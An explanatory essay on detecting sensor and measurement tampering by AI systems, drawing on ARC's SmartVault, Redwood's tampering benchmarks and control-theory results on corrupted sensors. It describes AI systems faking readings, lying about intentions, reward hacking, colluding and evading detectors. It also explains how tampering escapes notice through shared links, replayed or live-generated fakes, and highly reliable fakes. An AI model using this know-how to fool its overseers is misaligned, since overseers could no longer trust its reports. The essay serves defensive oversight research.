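# Why sensor tampering may be easier to detect than general deception

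## What is sensor tampering, and what is claimed about detecting it?

Sensor tampering, or measurement tampering, means making measurements show a good outcome that did not occur. It is a concern in AI safety because very often nobody can directly observe whether a system achieved what its developers wanted. Developers therefore train and judge the system by its score on something they can observe, such as test results, a camera image or an auditor's findings. The system can raise that score by doing the task or by interfering with the tests, the camera or the auditor. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding model that forces its unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) to pass instead of writing a program that works.

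Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Redwood Research have argued that sensor tampering may be easier to catch than other kinds of cheating, because a convincing fake has to make several measurements agree.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from ARC, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond and many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI system operates them. Its core is a *predictor*, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. People rate forecast videos, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure goes through many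 action sequences, and the system executes the one whose forecast gets the best rating from that model.

This procedure does not check the diamond itself. A plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal gets a top rating, but so does a plan that replaces it with a copy or tampers with the camera. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so the owner cannot tell a good plan from a bad one by reading it.

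Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors, but they do not want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated system might defeat every sensor, and they dislike the idea of an owner having to keep adding more to protect the diamond from the security system itself. Still, several sensors give an overseer more to work with than one does. The Alignment Research Center's late 2022 post *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a toy vault with three. The vault is a grid with walls, pushable rocks of various colours and weights, and a diamond that starts on a pressure plate. The plate reports the weight of whatever rests on it, and two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them. A robot moves around the grid for 200 timesteps, after which a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge. The robot can trap the robber, or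 it can let the diamond go and make sure that diamond-coloured objects are in front of the cameras and an object as heavy as the diamond is on the plate.

In this vault the *outcome*, the state of the world that the overseer cares about, is the diamond still being in its place. A *measurement*, or sensor reading, is an observation whose purpose is to show whether the outcome occurred. Four things can happen:

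| What happened | Camera 1 | Camera 2 | Plate | Name of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed where it was | diamond | diamond | right weight | real positive |
| The robber took it and all sensors work | empty | empty | no weight | plain negative |
| The robber took it and a diamond-coloured rock blocks camera 1 | diamond | empty | no weight | mixed readings |
| The robber took it, rocks block both cameras and another rock sits on the plate | diamond | diamond | right weight | fake positive |

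In a *real positive*, all measurements look good because the outcome occurred, and in a *fake positive* they all look good although it did not. In *mixed readings*, some measurements indicate the outcome and others indicate its absence. Roger and colleagues chose "real" and "fake" over "true positive" and "false positive" because those terms describe whether a detector reached the right verdict, whereas a fake positive is fake before anyone runs a detector. The problem is to tell the real positive from the fake positive when the overseer sees only the three sensor columns, which are identical for both.

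Roger and colleagues assume that the overseer has a *trusted set* of examples in which it is confident that no tampering took place, so the readings are accurate whether they are good or bad. The overseer also has a larger *untrusted set*, in which tampering may have taken place but the overseer does not know where. Both sets could arise in ordinary training. For example, a system might first learn by imitating human demonstrations, a stage at which people understand what it is doing and can rule out tampering. Developers then improve the system by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, and its plans may become hard to decipher. Examples from the imitation stage would be trusted and the later ones untrusted.

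Roger and colleagues give two reasons why the trusted set contains no labelled fakes. First, people may be unable to construct a fake that fools every measurement while still understanding the situation well enough to label it. Second, a label would have to rest on some further measurement, such as a person's judgment of the data, and a better fake could fool that too.

Roger and colleagues say "measurement" rather than "sensor" because Paul Christiano, first author of the ARC report, suggested that "sensor" gives people too narrow a picture. For example, a bank's website, a phone call to the bank and a record of transactions are all measurements of whether a company made its profit. Roger and colleagues use "tampering" only when the measurements are robust enough that they could not all fail together by chance, so a faulty program that happens to pass a sloppy test does not count.

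### What the predictor knows

Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that camera 1 will go on showing a diamond after a rock has blocked its view. Something in the predictor's computation must then reflect the rock, or the forecast would have been wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows in this sense when the overseer cannot check the answer. Training on questions that people can answer does not guarantee this, because Christiano and colleagues describe two ways for a model to answer all such questions correctly. It can translate what the predictor has computed into human terms, or it can work out what a person watching the video would believe. The answers differ only where the video would fool the person, and there the overseer has no correct answers to train on. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward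 and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem and proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not show that such training usually fails, but it suggests looking for help beyond feedback on answers, either inside the model or in the structure of a particular kind of question.

### Three ways to mislead an overseer

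Deception in general means causing someone to hold a false belief about anything, including one's own knowledge or intentions. Sensor tampering is one way of doing it. Three things that the vault's AI system might do show how much else there is:

- It plays last night's recording into the cable of camera 1, and the overseer sees a diamond on an empty pedestal.
- The overseer asks whether it intends to disable the alarm next week. It answers that it does not, although its plan includes exactly that.
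- It recommends a cheaper lock in a memo, reporting that the lock has had no break-ins for three years and that two neighbouring vaults use it. Both facts are true. The memo leaves out that the neighbouring vaults are empty, and the overseer concludes that the lock is safe.

Only the looped recording involves a corrupted measurement. When the system misstates its intentions, every camera and plate in the building still works correctly. One could call its answer a measurement of its intentions, but there would be no other measurement to compare it with. The memo does not even contain a false sentence.

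Christiano and colleagues limited their problem in a similar way. They note that whether a camera shows what is really in the room is a question about the outside world, which can be answered without settling what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". They concentrate on a "narrow" version of ELK, which clearly covers the looped recording but leaves out subtle manipulation. In their example of such manipulation, a person watches a ten-second advertisement, carefully chosen by a brilliant marketer, and decides five years later to devote his time to making paperclips. They do not expect narrow ELK to flag this, and hope to deal with it by other means.

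### The claim and its wording

In an appendix to their paper, Roger and colleagues write that detecting measurement tampering is likely to be "notably easier" than eliciting knowledge in arbitrary cases, where there may be no particular structure to exploit. They call this view "quite speculative" and are not confident that reliable detection is possible in all cases.

They treat detecting tampering as a special case of ELK. Any complete solution to ELK would therefore also detect tampering, so detecting tampering cannot be harder than solving ELK. They also claim that it may be "notably" easier, and they offer a possible explanation for the difference.

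Redwood compares detecting tampering with eliciting arbitrary knowledge, a problem that only overlaps with detecting deception in general. A system can know something its overseer doesn't without deceiving anyone. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that streams its laser range-finder data to a human operator. The operator cannot interpret the data, so the drone's system may have much better estimates of the shapes and distances of nearby objects. To conclude from Redwood's claim that tampering is easier to detect than deception in general, we also have to assume that at least some deception lacks the structure that makes tampering detectable. The false answer about the alarm and the memo about the lock are plausible examples, since neither requires the system to keep a set of readings consistent.

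The structure consists of two differences between real and fake positives. First, a failed attempt at tampering may leave evidence, such as one camera showing a diamond and the other an empty pedestal, whereas when a plan without tampering fails, the readings tend to be uniformly bad. Second, the readings in a real positive may agree for the same reason as they do in the trusted set, while in a fake positive they agree for a different reason.

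A single yes-or-no measurement supports neither of these. Suppose the vault's only instrument is a lamp that turns green when the plate bears the right weight. The robber takes the diamond, and the robot pushes a rock that is too light onto the plate. The lamp is red, as it would have been after a theft with no tampering, so the readings show no trace of the failed attempt. If the rock has the right weight, the lamp is green, but with only one instrument there is no agreement between readings for an overseer to investigate. With three yes-or-no instruments, there are eight possible patterns of readings, and in six of them the instruments disagree.

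Separate instruments are not strictly necessary, though. Roger and colleagues point out that one measurement, such as a video, is enough if it contains enough information. ARC's post notes that an image of a diamond is a pattern of millions of pixels, and that the diamond keeps the same position and appearance from one frame to the next. A clumsily looped recording might show the shadows jumping back every few minutes. In a skilful loop, the frames match because someone copied them, rather than because the same diamond is still lying under the same light.

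### Where the argument came from

The December 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) used sensor tampering as the motivating example for a much wider problem. It already included the idea that a fake scene looks normal only because someone did extra work to make it look that way. In a follow-up post, ARC examined proposals from other researchers and found two hopes behind them. One was that more sensors or experiments would reveal that something was wrong. The other was that plans to tamper covertly would resemble plans to tamper visibly. The post describes situations in which each hope would fail. In one, an army of tiny machines replaces everything in the room with replicas and fakes the result of almost any experiment. The post claims only that such failures are possible and does not estimate how likely they are.

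ARC's late 2022 post then proposed identifying the "normal reason" why the diamond appears on camera and testing whether that reason still applies in a new case. Redwood's August 2023 paper credits Christiano and Xu with many of the ideas, presents the two differences together, and reports uneven results from tests of several detectors.

### Why it would matter for oversight

Roger and colleagues describe a scheme in which developers give a human overseer an AI system's inputs and outputs, along with redundant measurements of every consequence that could help in judging its work. These measurements must be reliable when nobody tampers with them, but they need not withstand tampering by the system. Developers use a detector to train the system not to tamper, and the overseer can then trust the measurements. Some tampering during this process is acceptable, as long as the detector learns from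 it and training drives its frequency towards zero.

Roger and colleagues think that if this worked, people could oversee quite powerful systems with reasonable accuracy on many tasks they otherwise couldn't oversee. The results would have to be measurable soon after the action, in most cases perhaps within a week, because training needs prompt feedback. Their example is an AI system that runs a power plant. The worst ordinary failures there, such as reselling bought electricity instead of generating it or hacking the meters, are concrete and appear quickly, so an overseer with accurate readings would notice them. They judge that detecting sensor tampering offers the best combination of importance and tractability among all the cases of ELK.

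Some work does not break down into results of this kind. One example given is research on AI alignment itself, where people might recognise a full solution once they had it but be very poor at judging the steps towards it. A system that quietly avoided doing good research would not need to tamper with any measurement, so even a perfect tampering detector would not flag it.

Measurements also come after the action, which is too late if a single action could cause a catastrophe. For such actions, the overseer would have to judge the predictor's forecast of the readings before anyone carries out the plan, as the owner of the SmartVault does. Both the predictor and the detector then have to be extremely reliable, because one miss may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Roger and colleagues point out that the misses might not be random. If the predictor colluded with the system that chooses the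 actions, the misses could coincide with that system's attempts to take control.

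## What traces does a partly failed attempt leave?

If the vault's robot tries to trap the robber and fails, the robber takes the diamond and the theft affects every sensor, so both cameras show an empty pedestal and the plate registers no weight. If the robot instead lets the diamond go and tries to fake its presence, it must fool each sensor separately, and it can succeed at one and fail at another. Roger and colleagues give an example in which two cameras watch a diamond and the AI hacks only one, which makes the footage from the two blatantly inconsistent. Hacking both cameras is still not enough if the footage looks fake.

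Botched tampering can therefore leave a contradiction for the overseer to investigate, which a botched honest plan usually does not.

One of Redwood's datasets consists of short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault that at first contains a diamond. Each program then takes three measurements: the greatest shine of any object in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents. If the robber just removes the diamond, all three come out bad. In one fake positive, the protector fakes each measurement with a separate step. It adds a rock as hard as a diamond, overwrites the function that reports the shine, and overwrites the one that prints the contents. If it skipped any of these steps, some measurements would be good and others bad.

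### How much does a mixed reading tell the overseer?

Roger and colleagues put no numbers on this argument, but a simple model shows what it depends on. Suppose the diamond is gone and the robot tries to fool k sensors. It succeeds at each with probability q, independently of the others. It then fools all of them with probability qᵏ and none of them with probability (1 − q)ᵏ. In all remaining cases the readings are mixed, which gives

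P(mixed) = 1 − qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If the robot fools each of three sensors with probability q = 0.9, it fools all three in 72.9% of attempts and none in 0.1%. In the remaining 27.0%, it fools only some of them, so their readings contradict each other.

Sensors also disagree sometimes without tampering. Suppose each has a 1% chance of showing the opposite of the truth. If the diamond is in place and nobody tampers, three sensors disagree with probability 1 − 0.99³ − 0.01³, or 2.97%. The probability is the same after a failure without tampering, when the correct readings are all bad. Mixed readings are therefore about nine times as likely with tampering as without it.

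Whether a factor of nine is enough depends on how common tampering is. If the robot tampers in 100 cases out of 10,000, about 27 of those produce mixed readings, while the 9,900 honest cases produce about 294. Only about one in twelve mixed readings would come from tampering. A mixed reading may well justify a visit to the vault, but it is far from proof that the robot tampered.

With ten sensors, the same robot fools all of them only 34.9% of the time, and the readings are mixed in 65.1% of its attempts. But accidental faults are also more common with ten sensors, and they produce mixed readings in 9.56% of cases without tampering. Mixed readings are therefore about seven times as likely under tampering, down from nine. The overseer can still gain from the extra sensors by counting how many report an empty vault. At least two sensors, but not all ten, do so in 26.4% of tampering attempts.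 The same result occurs in 0.43% of cases when the diamond is in place and nobody tampers, so it is about 62 times as likely under tampering.

All of this disappears if the robot is better at its job. At q = 0.99 it fails at each sensor 1% of the time, exactly as often as an honest sensor fails by itself, and the formula gives the same result for both:

| | All good, 3 sensors | Mixed, 3 sensors | All good, 10 sensors | Mixed, 10 sensors |
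|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, no tampering, 1% faults | 97.0% | 2.97% | 90.4% | 9.56% |
| Diamond gone, q = 0.9 | 72.9% | 27.0% | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| Diamond gone, q = 0.99 | 97.0% | 2.97% | 90.4% | 9.56% |
| Diamond gone, q = 0.999 | 99.7% | 0.30% | 99.0% | 1.00% |

The first and third rows match for any number of sensors. Counting the sensors that disagree doesn't help either, because the number of bad readings follows the same distribution in both cases. An overseer who had only the yes-or-no readings from a thousand such sensors could not tell the robot's tampering from ordinary faults. At q = 0.999, a contradiction is even evidence against tampering, since untampered sensors disagree more often than faked ones.

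The trace therefore depends on the tamperer failing more often than the sensors do. Making the sensors more reliable can restore it, but adding more of them can't. If the fault rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, mixed readings from three sensors again become about ten times as likely under tampering by the robot with q = 0.99 as without tampering. This works only as long as the overseer can keep improving the sensors faster than the robot improves. In a review of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, Redwood's LessWrong post about the paper, a reader doubts that people can construct robust and redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI systems to do.

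The model also favors the overseer by assuming that the robot's attempts to tamper with each sensor succeed or fail independently. If all the readings pass through one recorder, a robot that gains control of it can falsify them all at once.

### Innocent disagreement

For some tasks, readings often disagree without any tampering. Another Redwood dataset asks whether a program is correct, with the program's tests as the measurements. A function that should add two numbers but mistakenly doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 but would fail 1 + 2 = 3. In this dataset, 45% of the untrusted examples are incorrect programs that pass some of their tests, so Roger and colleagues do not count disagreement there as strong evidence of tampering. They say the same of a dataset about properties of texts, in which measurements can disagree by chance.

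Partly failed tampering stands out only if the measurements would have agreed without it. Two cameras pointed at one pedestal should agree because both show whether the same diamond is there. Two tests of a program check different inputs, so a half-right program can pass one and fail the other without any tampering.

A third dataset falls somewhere in between. In its stories, an AI has a profit target, and an auditor checks its results on the bank's website, by calling the bank, and by going through the transactions. Roger and colleagues think disagreement between these checks is quite strong evidence of tampering, except when the website and the bank both confirm the profit and the transaction records don't, which can happen for harmless reasons. They also record whether the auditor would notice clear signs of interference during each check. Recognising the website as a forgery, for example,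 is evidence of tampering even if all three measurements come out negative.

### From failed attempts to successful ones

An overseer who only looks for contradictions between sensors catches only the tampering attempts that partly fail. In the example with three sensors and q = 0.9, the overseer misses the 72.9% of attempts in which every reading is good. A useful detector has to learn something from the partial failures that also applies to the successes. Redwood tried to do this by training a probe, a small classifier that takes the predictor's internal state as input, using mixed readings as the examples of tampering.

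The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* gives some reason to expect covert sensor tampering to resemble obvious tampering. To replace a camera's picture, a system has to specify somehow what the camera should show. If it had specified something slightly different, almost the same actions would have put a physically impossible scene on the screen, and anyone could see that the picture was false. People could then reject the covert plan because it resembles the obvious one, even without understanding how either works. They could also interrupt a suspicious plan halfway, when experiments might still easily expose the tampering.

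The post also describes plans without such neighbours. Suppose an AI first installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions produce a certain hash, a short code computed from the whole sequence. Changing any one action changes the hash, so the device stops the AI and no tampering takes place, visible or covert. A less contrived case is a chaotic environment, in which a small change at step 17 affects what the AI can do at step 140. To produce a visible fake instead of a covert one, the AI would have to act differently from early on. The two plans might be similar in some abstract sense that is meaningful to the AI and still look quite different to a person.

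Such brittle plans matter for training even if they are rare. The Alignment Research Center points out that if developers select against the tampering they can recognise, brittle plans may be what is left.

A detector can learn the wrong rule even from good examples if it is trained only on trusted cases and mixed readings. Both "there is tampering here" and "the overseer would find evidence of tampering here" separate those cases perfectly. The second rule fails on a successful fake, where there is tampering but the overseer would find nothing. Roger and colleagues ran into this problem when they added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's measurements would be inconsistent and whether there would be evidence of tampering. Their probe no longer worked. They call this version quite unrealistic, since real plans don't state whether they will leave evidence, but a predictor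 that inferred what the overseer would find could cause the same failure.

### What would it mean for evidence to be "plausible"?

Roger and colleagues try to describe what failed and successful tampering have in common. They write that if an action attempts to tamper, it should be "plausible" in a particular sense for the overseer to see evidence of wrongdoing. A bungled fake and a perfect one both fit this description, because even the perfect one could have left evidence. An honest plan does not, since bungling it would only have produced bad readings. They say they do not know how to use this idea effectively, or whether it is "even fully coherent".

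Their hesitation is understandable, because it is unclear what "plausible" means for a single attempt. For the robot with q = 0.9, it could mean the 27% chance of mixed readings, but that figure describes a large number of attempts. A single plan in a particular vault either leaves evidence or does not. To say that it *could* have left evidence, one has to specify what would have been different, such as the rock being slightly too dark or the robot taking a different step. The answer can depend on this choice. With the hash device installed, a different step leads to no tampering at all, while a rock of the wrong colour might still reveal the fake.

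The overseer cannot observe what nearly happened, but it may be able to inspect a model that predicts the sensor readings. Roger and colleagues say that the same structure might have to exist in this predictor. When an action attempts to tamper, the predictor would have to assign some plausible probability to readings that show evidence of tampering. For instance, if it cannot determine whether the rock matches the diamond's colour, it has to assign some probability to the cameras contradicting each other. Experiments are needed to test whether a trained predictor represents this possibility in a form that a detector can find.

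### Attempts without traces, and attempts by others

Roger and colleagues say it is unclear whether overseers can set up their measurements so that failed tampering is likely to leave evidence. Some kinds of failed tampering may leave none. Suppose the robot tries to guess the password of the recorder that stores all the readings. If it guesses wrong, the recorder still shows an empty pedestal and an unloaded plate, just as it would after a theft that the robot had honestly tried to prevent. These uniformly bad readings are supposed to be characteristic of honest failure.

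Tampering can also go unnoticed when the diamond is still there. If the robot puts a diamond-coloured rock in front of camera 1 and the robber then fails to take the diamond, camera 2 and the plate will also indicate a diamond. In half of the data generated for the Python vault, the diamond is present but at least one measurement would have been good without it. Roger and colleagues keep these cases in the training set but exclude them when testing detectors, because detecting whether the diamond is present would remove the incentive to tamper just as well as detecting tampering would.

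Tampering by other people causes a different difficulty. In some of the stories, hackers try to convince the auditor that the AI missed its profit target. Suppose the AI made the profit and also kept the hackers away from the bank's website. All the readings are good and accurate. But the auditor could plausibly have seen evidence of tampering, because the hackers might have reached one of the checks. The case therefore looks the same by this criterion as one in which the AI itself successfully faked every reading.

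A detector that treated both cases alike would lead developers to penalise a system for defending the sensors. Roger and colleagues note that if they could separate the two, they could possibly train the system to protect the measurements from outsiders. They expect outside tampering not to matter in most scenarios. That expectation seems reasonable for a coding model whose tests run on a closed machine, but less so for a vault, where an outsider is already trying to steal the diamond.

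### Training removes the failures

Even where failed tampering leaves clear traces, examples of it may become scarce. A system rewarded only when all measurements are good gets nothing for incomplete tampering, so training pushes it either to achieve the outcome or to tamper more thoroughly. Roger and colleagues expect that this might produce many real positives and many fake ones, with very little in between.

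In the model with three sensors, 1,000 tampering attempts at q = 0.9 give the overseer about 270 mixed readings to learn from and 729 complete fakes. If training raises q to 0.999, 1,000 attempts give about 3 mixed readings and 997 complete fakes. The detector loses its examples just as the fakes become harder to notice. Redwood's own data are much more favorable to the detector. Of the 20,000 untrusted programs in the Python vault's training set, 15% have mixed readings, spread evenly over the six possible patterns, and 10% are fake positives. The researchers chose these proportions, and a system under training would have no reason to produce them.

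Roger and colleagues propose two ways to make up the shortage:

- People construct examples of partial tampering by hand. Fooling every measurement at once may be too difficult for them, but fooling some of them is probably possible.
- Developers fine-tune a copy of the system with a changed objective that encourages tampering, for example by penalising inconsistent measurements less heavily, and let it generate many plans. They could do this in a separate environment where tampering does less harm.

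The first proposal avoids much of the difficulty of getting labelled fakes into the trusted set, because a person who covers one camera knows what is in the room and can leave the other sensors alone. Roger and colleagues say they left such examples out of their trusted sets mostly for simplicity. The drawback is that people will tamper only in ways that occur to them. The second proposal may yield failures closer to what the system would do, but only if its behaviour in the safer environment carries over to the real one. Developers may also need many complete fakes for their detectors, and collecting these from a system already in use would be a problem.

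Researchers who study reward hacking, the wider category of getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score is computed, have faced a similar shortage of natural examples and used similar remedies. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian's *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) notes that earlier work was limited because natural examples were hard to obtain or induce, and it provides synthetic ones in 54 subcategories. For *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), researchers collected transcripts of AI agents doing research. The agents rarely hacked when their instructions prohibited it, and the hacks that occurred were of only a few types, such as fabricating results, so the researchers inserted hacks into existing transcripts. Their benchmark has 128 transcripts with synthetic hacks and 41 with natural ones.

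The shortage in this case came from the instructions rather than from training on the measurements, but inserting hacks to remedy it carries a risk in both cases. An inserted hack can leave traces that a real one would not. If a transcript shows an agent altering a file and the later output doesn't reflect the change, a detector can learn to spot the insertion instead of the hack. *Aligning Autoresearch* used two language models to check, among other things, whether what followed each insertion was consistent with it.

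*HackTrace* (2026) takes an approach closer to Redwood's second proposal. Its 173,561 records of models writing code come from prompts designed to make the models cheat. It also reports that using the resulting detectors as a training signal can teach a model to hide the behaviour they penalise. The researchers observed such evasion against a detector that reads the model's text.

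## How many sensors must be corrupted to give a consistent false picture?

In the calculations with three and ten sensors, the robot succeeded or failed at each sensor by chance. Control engineers, who protect power grids and water plants, assume a more dangerous attacker that chooses which sensors to corrupt and can make them show anything. They limit only how many sensors it can corrupt. If a plant follows known equations, they can calculate exactly how many corrupted sensors it takes to hide its true state.

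### When is corruption invisible?

Suppose an overseer has p sensors whose readings depend on the state of the plant in a known, linear way:

y = Hx + a.

Here x is the true state, a list of numbers such as temperatures and positions, and y is the list of readings. The matrix H, a table of numbers, converts any state into the readings that working sensors would show. The corruption, a, lists the error in each sensor's reading, which is zero for sensors that work properly. The overseer knows H and y, but not x or a.

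To test the readings, the overseer looks for the state x̂ that fits them best, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, and computes the residual

r = y − Hx̂,

which is the part of the readings that this state does not explain. Leaving random noise aside for now, a residual other than zero means that no state of the plant could have produced these readings, so at least one of them is false.

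Corruption leaves the residual at zero, and so goes undetected, exactly when the false readings match some possible state. If a = Hc for some list of numbers c, the readings are y = Hx + Hc = H(x + c), which is what working sensors would show in the state x + c. If a does not have this form, the residual is not zero.

If an attacker can hide the true state by corrupting only s sensors, all the other sensors must give the same readings in the true state and the false one, so their readings alone don't determine the state. Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) prove in *On Redundant Observability* that the residual test catches every corruption of up to s sensors if and only if the readings left after removing any s sensors still determine the state.

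### Three thermometers in one room

In the simplest example, a room at 20 °C has three thermometers, and an attacker makes some of them read 5 °C too high. The best-fitting temperature is the average of the three readings.

| Altered thermometers | Readings | Best fit | Residuals | What the overseer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 0, 0, 0 | the right temperature |
| one | 25, 20, 20 | 21.7 | +3.3, −1.7, −1.7 | something is wrong, and the majority is right |
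| two | 25, 25, 20 | 23.3 | +1.7, +1.7, −3.3 | something is wrong, but the majority is wrong too |
| three | 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 0, 0, 0 | nothing |

Any one of the three thermometers is enough to determine the room's temperature, so the overseer can detect alterations to up to two of them. Finding the true temperature is harder, because readings of 25, 25 and 20 could come from a room at 25 °C with one altered thermometer or a room at 20 °C with two.

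*Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) shows that this ambiguity is the only obstacle to correction. An overseer can correct the corruption of up to s sensors unless two different states both explain the readings with at most s corrupted sensors each. Two such explanations can involve 2s sensors between them, so correction requires that the readings still determine the state after any 2s sensors are removed, twice as many as for detection. With three thermometers, the overseer can correct one altered reading, but only by assuming that the attacker could not reach two thermometers.

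*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) explains the same limits using error-correcting codes, which protect messages by making any two valid ones differ in many places. In its example, two possible states of a system with five sensors give the same reading only on sensor 1. After an attack, sensors 2 and 3 match one state, and sensors 4 and 5 match the other. The attacker could have corrupted either pair, and the readings don't show which.

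Correcting tampering takes more honest sensors than detecting it, and adding sensors does not change this. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) points out that nobody can reliably reconstruct the state once an attacker controls half of the sensors or more. With a hundred thermometers in one room, a defender could detect any alteration of up to 99 of them, but could reliably recover the right temperature only if the attacker controlled no more than 49.

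For catching tampering, detection is usually enough. An overseer who sees one sensor contradict ninety-nine others can send somebody to look at the room.

### The total number of sensors can mislead

The rule requires that the remaining sensors still determine the state after *any* s sensors are removed, and having many sensors does not guarantee this. Suppose the vault has fifty cameras and one pressure plate, and a thief replaces the diamond with a glass copy that looks right but weighs too little. All fifty cameras work properly, but their images would look the same with the real diamond. Only the plate's reading would reveal the swap, so the thief has to falsify only that reading. Engineers call the smallest number of sensors that an attacker must corrupt to stay undetected the *security index*, which is 1 in this vault.

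Known laws of motion can raise the index because they connect readings taken at different times. Suppose two sensors report the position of a trolley that rolls at constant speed, and a third reports its speed. At any single moment, only the third sensor's reading depends on the speed, so a false speed reading contradicts nothing. One second later, the trolley has moved by a distance that depends on its speed, so the false reading contradicts both position sensors. Fawzi and colleagues' condition for correction accounts for this by requiring that any two different starting states produce different readings, at some time during the observation, on more than 2s sensors.

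An outcome is therefore easier to protect if it affects many other things that somebody measures. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for data in which the causal links between variables are known. For example, an odd pressure reading may come from a faulty gauge, which changes only that reading, or from a real change in pressure, which also affects whatever depends on the pressure. If nothing in the data depends on the pressure, and both causes produce the same kinds of odd values, the two are impossible to tell apart. A diamond lying on a pedestal affects few other things, so few other measurements could reveal a fake.

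Suhr and colleagues also prefer the explanation with the fewest separate failures. This makes sense for accidental faults, but it can lead to the wrong conclusion when someone is deliberately faking readings. If the thermometers read 25, 25 and 20 and both 25s are fake, the explanation with the fewest failures is still that the 20 is wrong.

Real sensors are also slightly inaccurate, so the residual is rarely exactly zero. Lee and colleagues raise an alarm only if some sensor's residual exceeds √p times the largest possible noise. For three thermometers accurate to 0.2 °C, the threshold is about 0.35 °C. Raising one thermometer by 0.5 °C would produce a residual of about 0.33 °C and no alarm, but would shift the estimated temperature by only 0.17 °C. Lee and colleagues prove that corruption below the threshold can never shift the estimate by more than a fixed multiple of the noise, as long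 as the attacker corrupts no more sensors than the detection rule allows. An attacker can therefore hide only small falsehoods. This is enough protection when the concern is a missing diamond, but perhaps not when it is a company missing its profit target by a fraction of a percent.

### Shared points of failure

These results count sensors that an attacker has to corrupt separately. Fawzi and colleagues note that an apparently corrupted sensor may be a working sensor whose communication link to the receiver is corrupted. If a hundred thermometers send their readings over one link, an attacker who controls that link can change all hundred readings. The link is a *shared point of failure*, a component through which several measurements pass.

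A small extension of the earlier model shows how much this matters. Suppose a fraction c of tampering attempts captures a link that all k sensors share. The other attempts work as before, so the chance of a full fake is

P(all good) = c + (1 − c)qᵏ,

which is never less than c. With c = 5% and q = 0.9, the robot fools all of three sensors in 74.3% of attempts, all of ten in 38.1%, and all of fifty in 5.5%. Beyond that, extra sensors achieve almost nothing. The 5% is unlikely to stay fixed either, because training that rewards good readings would favour attempts on the link over attempts on single sensors.

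Shared points of failure can be hard to spot. Two cameras with separate cables may run the same faulty software, and an auditor who checks a bank's website and then calls the bank may get both answers from one database. This ordinarily causes no trouble, because the readings agree with each other and with the truth.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes an extreme case. If a sensor reading is whatever ends up in a dataset in a data centre, that dataset is a shared point of failure for every sensor in the world. AI systems that successfully rebelled could erase any evidence the sensors had recorded, so no reading would reveal the rebellion.

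Making false readings agree with each other may be the easier part of the faker's job. The protector in the Python vault faked each measurement separately, but a more capable system could invent a single scene, such as an undisturbed room, and derive every reading from it, so that the readings would agree automatically.

The theorems still hold in this case, because they don't assume that consistency is hard to fake. Mishra and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker that knows the plant's equations and has unlimited computing power. The contradiction comes from the sensors the attacker cannot reach, which keep reporting the true state however convincing the false picture is. Overseers facing a capable attacker should therefore worry less about how many readings must agree than about whether any sensors are out of its reach.

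### Recorded readings and the secret test signal

An attacker can replay recorded sensor readings instead of inventing false ones. Readings from a normal day already agree with each other because a real state of the plant produced them. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) notes that an attacker can do this without detailed knowledge of the plant or its control logic.

The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer virus discovered in 2010 that targeted Siemens industrial control systems. It made machinery run outside its normal range while showing operators normal readings it had recorded earlier. Comparing those readings with one another would not have revealed the tampering.

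*Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes a defence called *physical watermarking*, in which the defender adds random noise to the commands that control the plant and checks whether the plant responds as its dynamics require. Genuine sensor readings show the response to the current noise, which readings recorded earlier cannot contain.

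In the vault, the overseer could dim the lamps at secret, random moments. A working camera would show the room getting darker at exactly those moments, unlike a loop of last night's footage. If the overseer tosses a coin at each of 20 moments to decide whether to dim the lamps, a recording has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching the whole sequence.

The random commands disturb the plant. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2019) seeks the signal that best balances detection against control performance, using a method that learns the plant's unknown parameters while it runs. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* mentions a scheme that reduces the disturbance by applying the signal only periodically, and a simpler alternative that adds timestamps to the data.

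A watermark works well against recordings but much less well against a fake generated live. If the system generating the camera picture detects that the lamps have dimmed, it can darken the picture to match. To catch this, the overseer would have to hide the signal from the system long enough for the fake picture to change noticeably late. This is difficult in the SmartVault, where the AI operates the actuators and may have access to every sensor in the room.

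Control over actuators also makes the general problem harder. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) gives the stricter condition for an attacker that can corrupt up to r actuators as well as s sensors. The remaining readings must still determine the state after any 2s sensors are removed, even if any 2r of the actuators are acting in ways the overseer does not know.

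### How well do detectors work in industrial plants?

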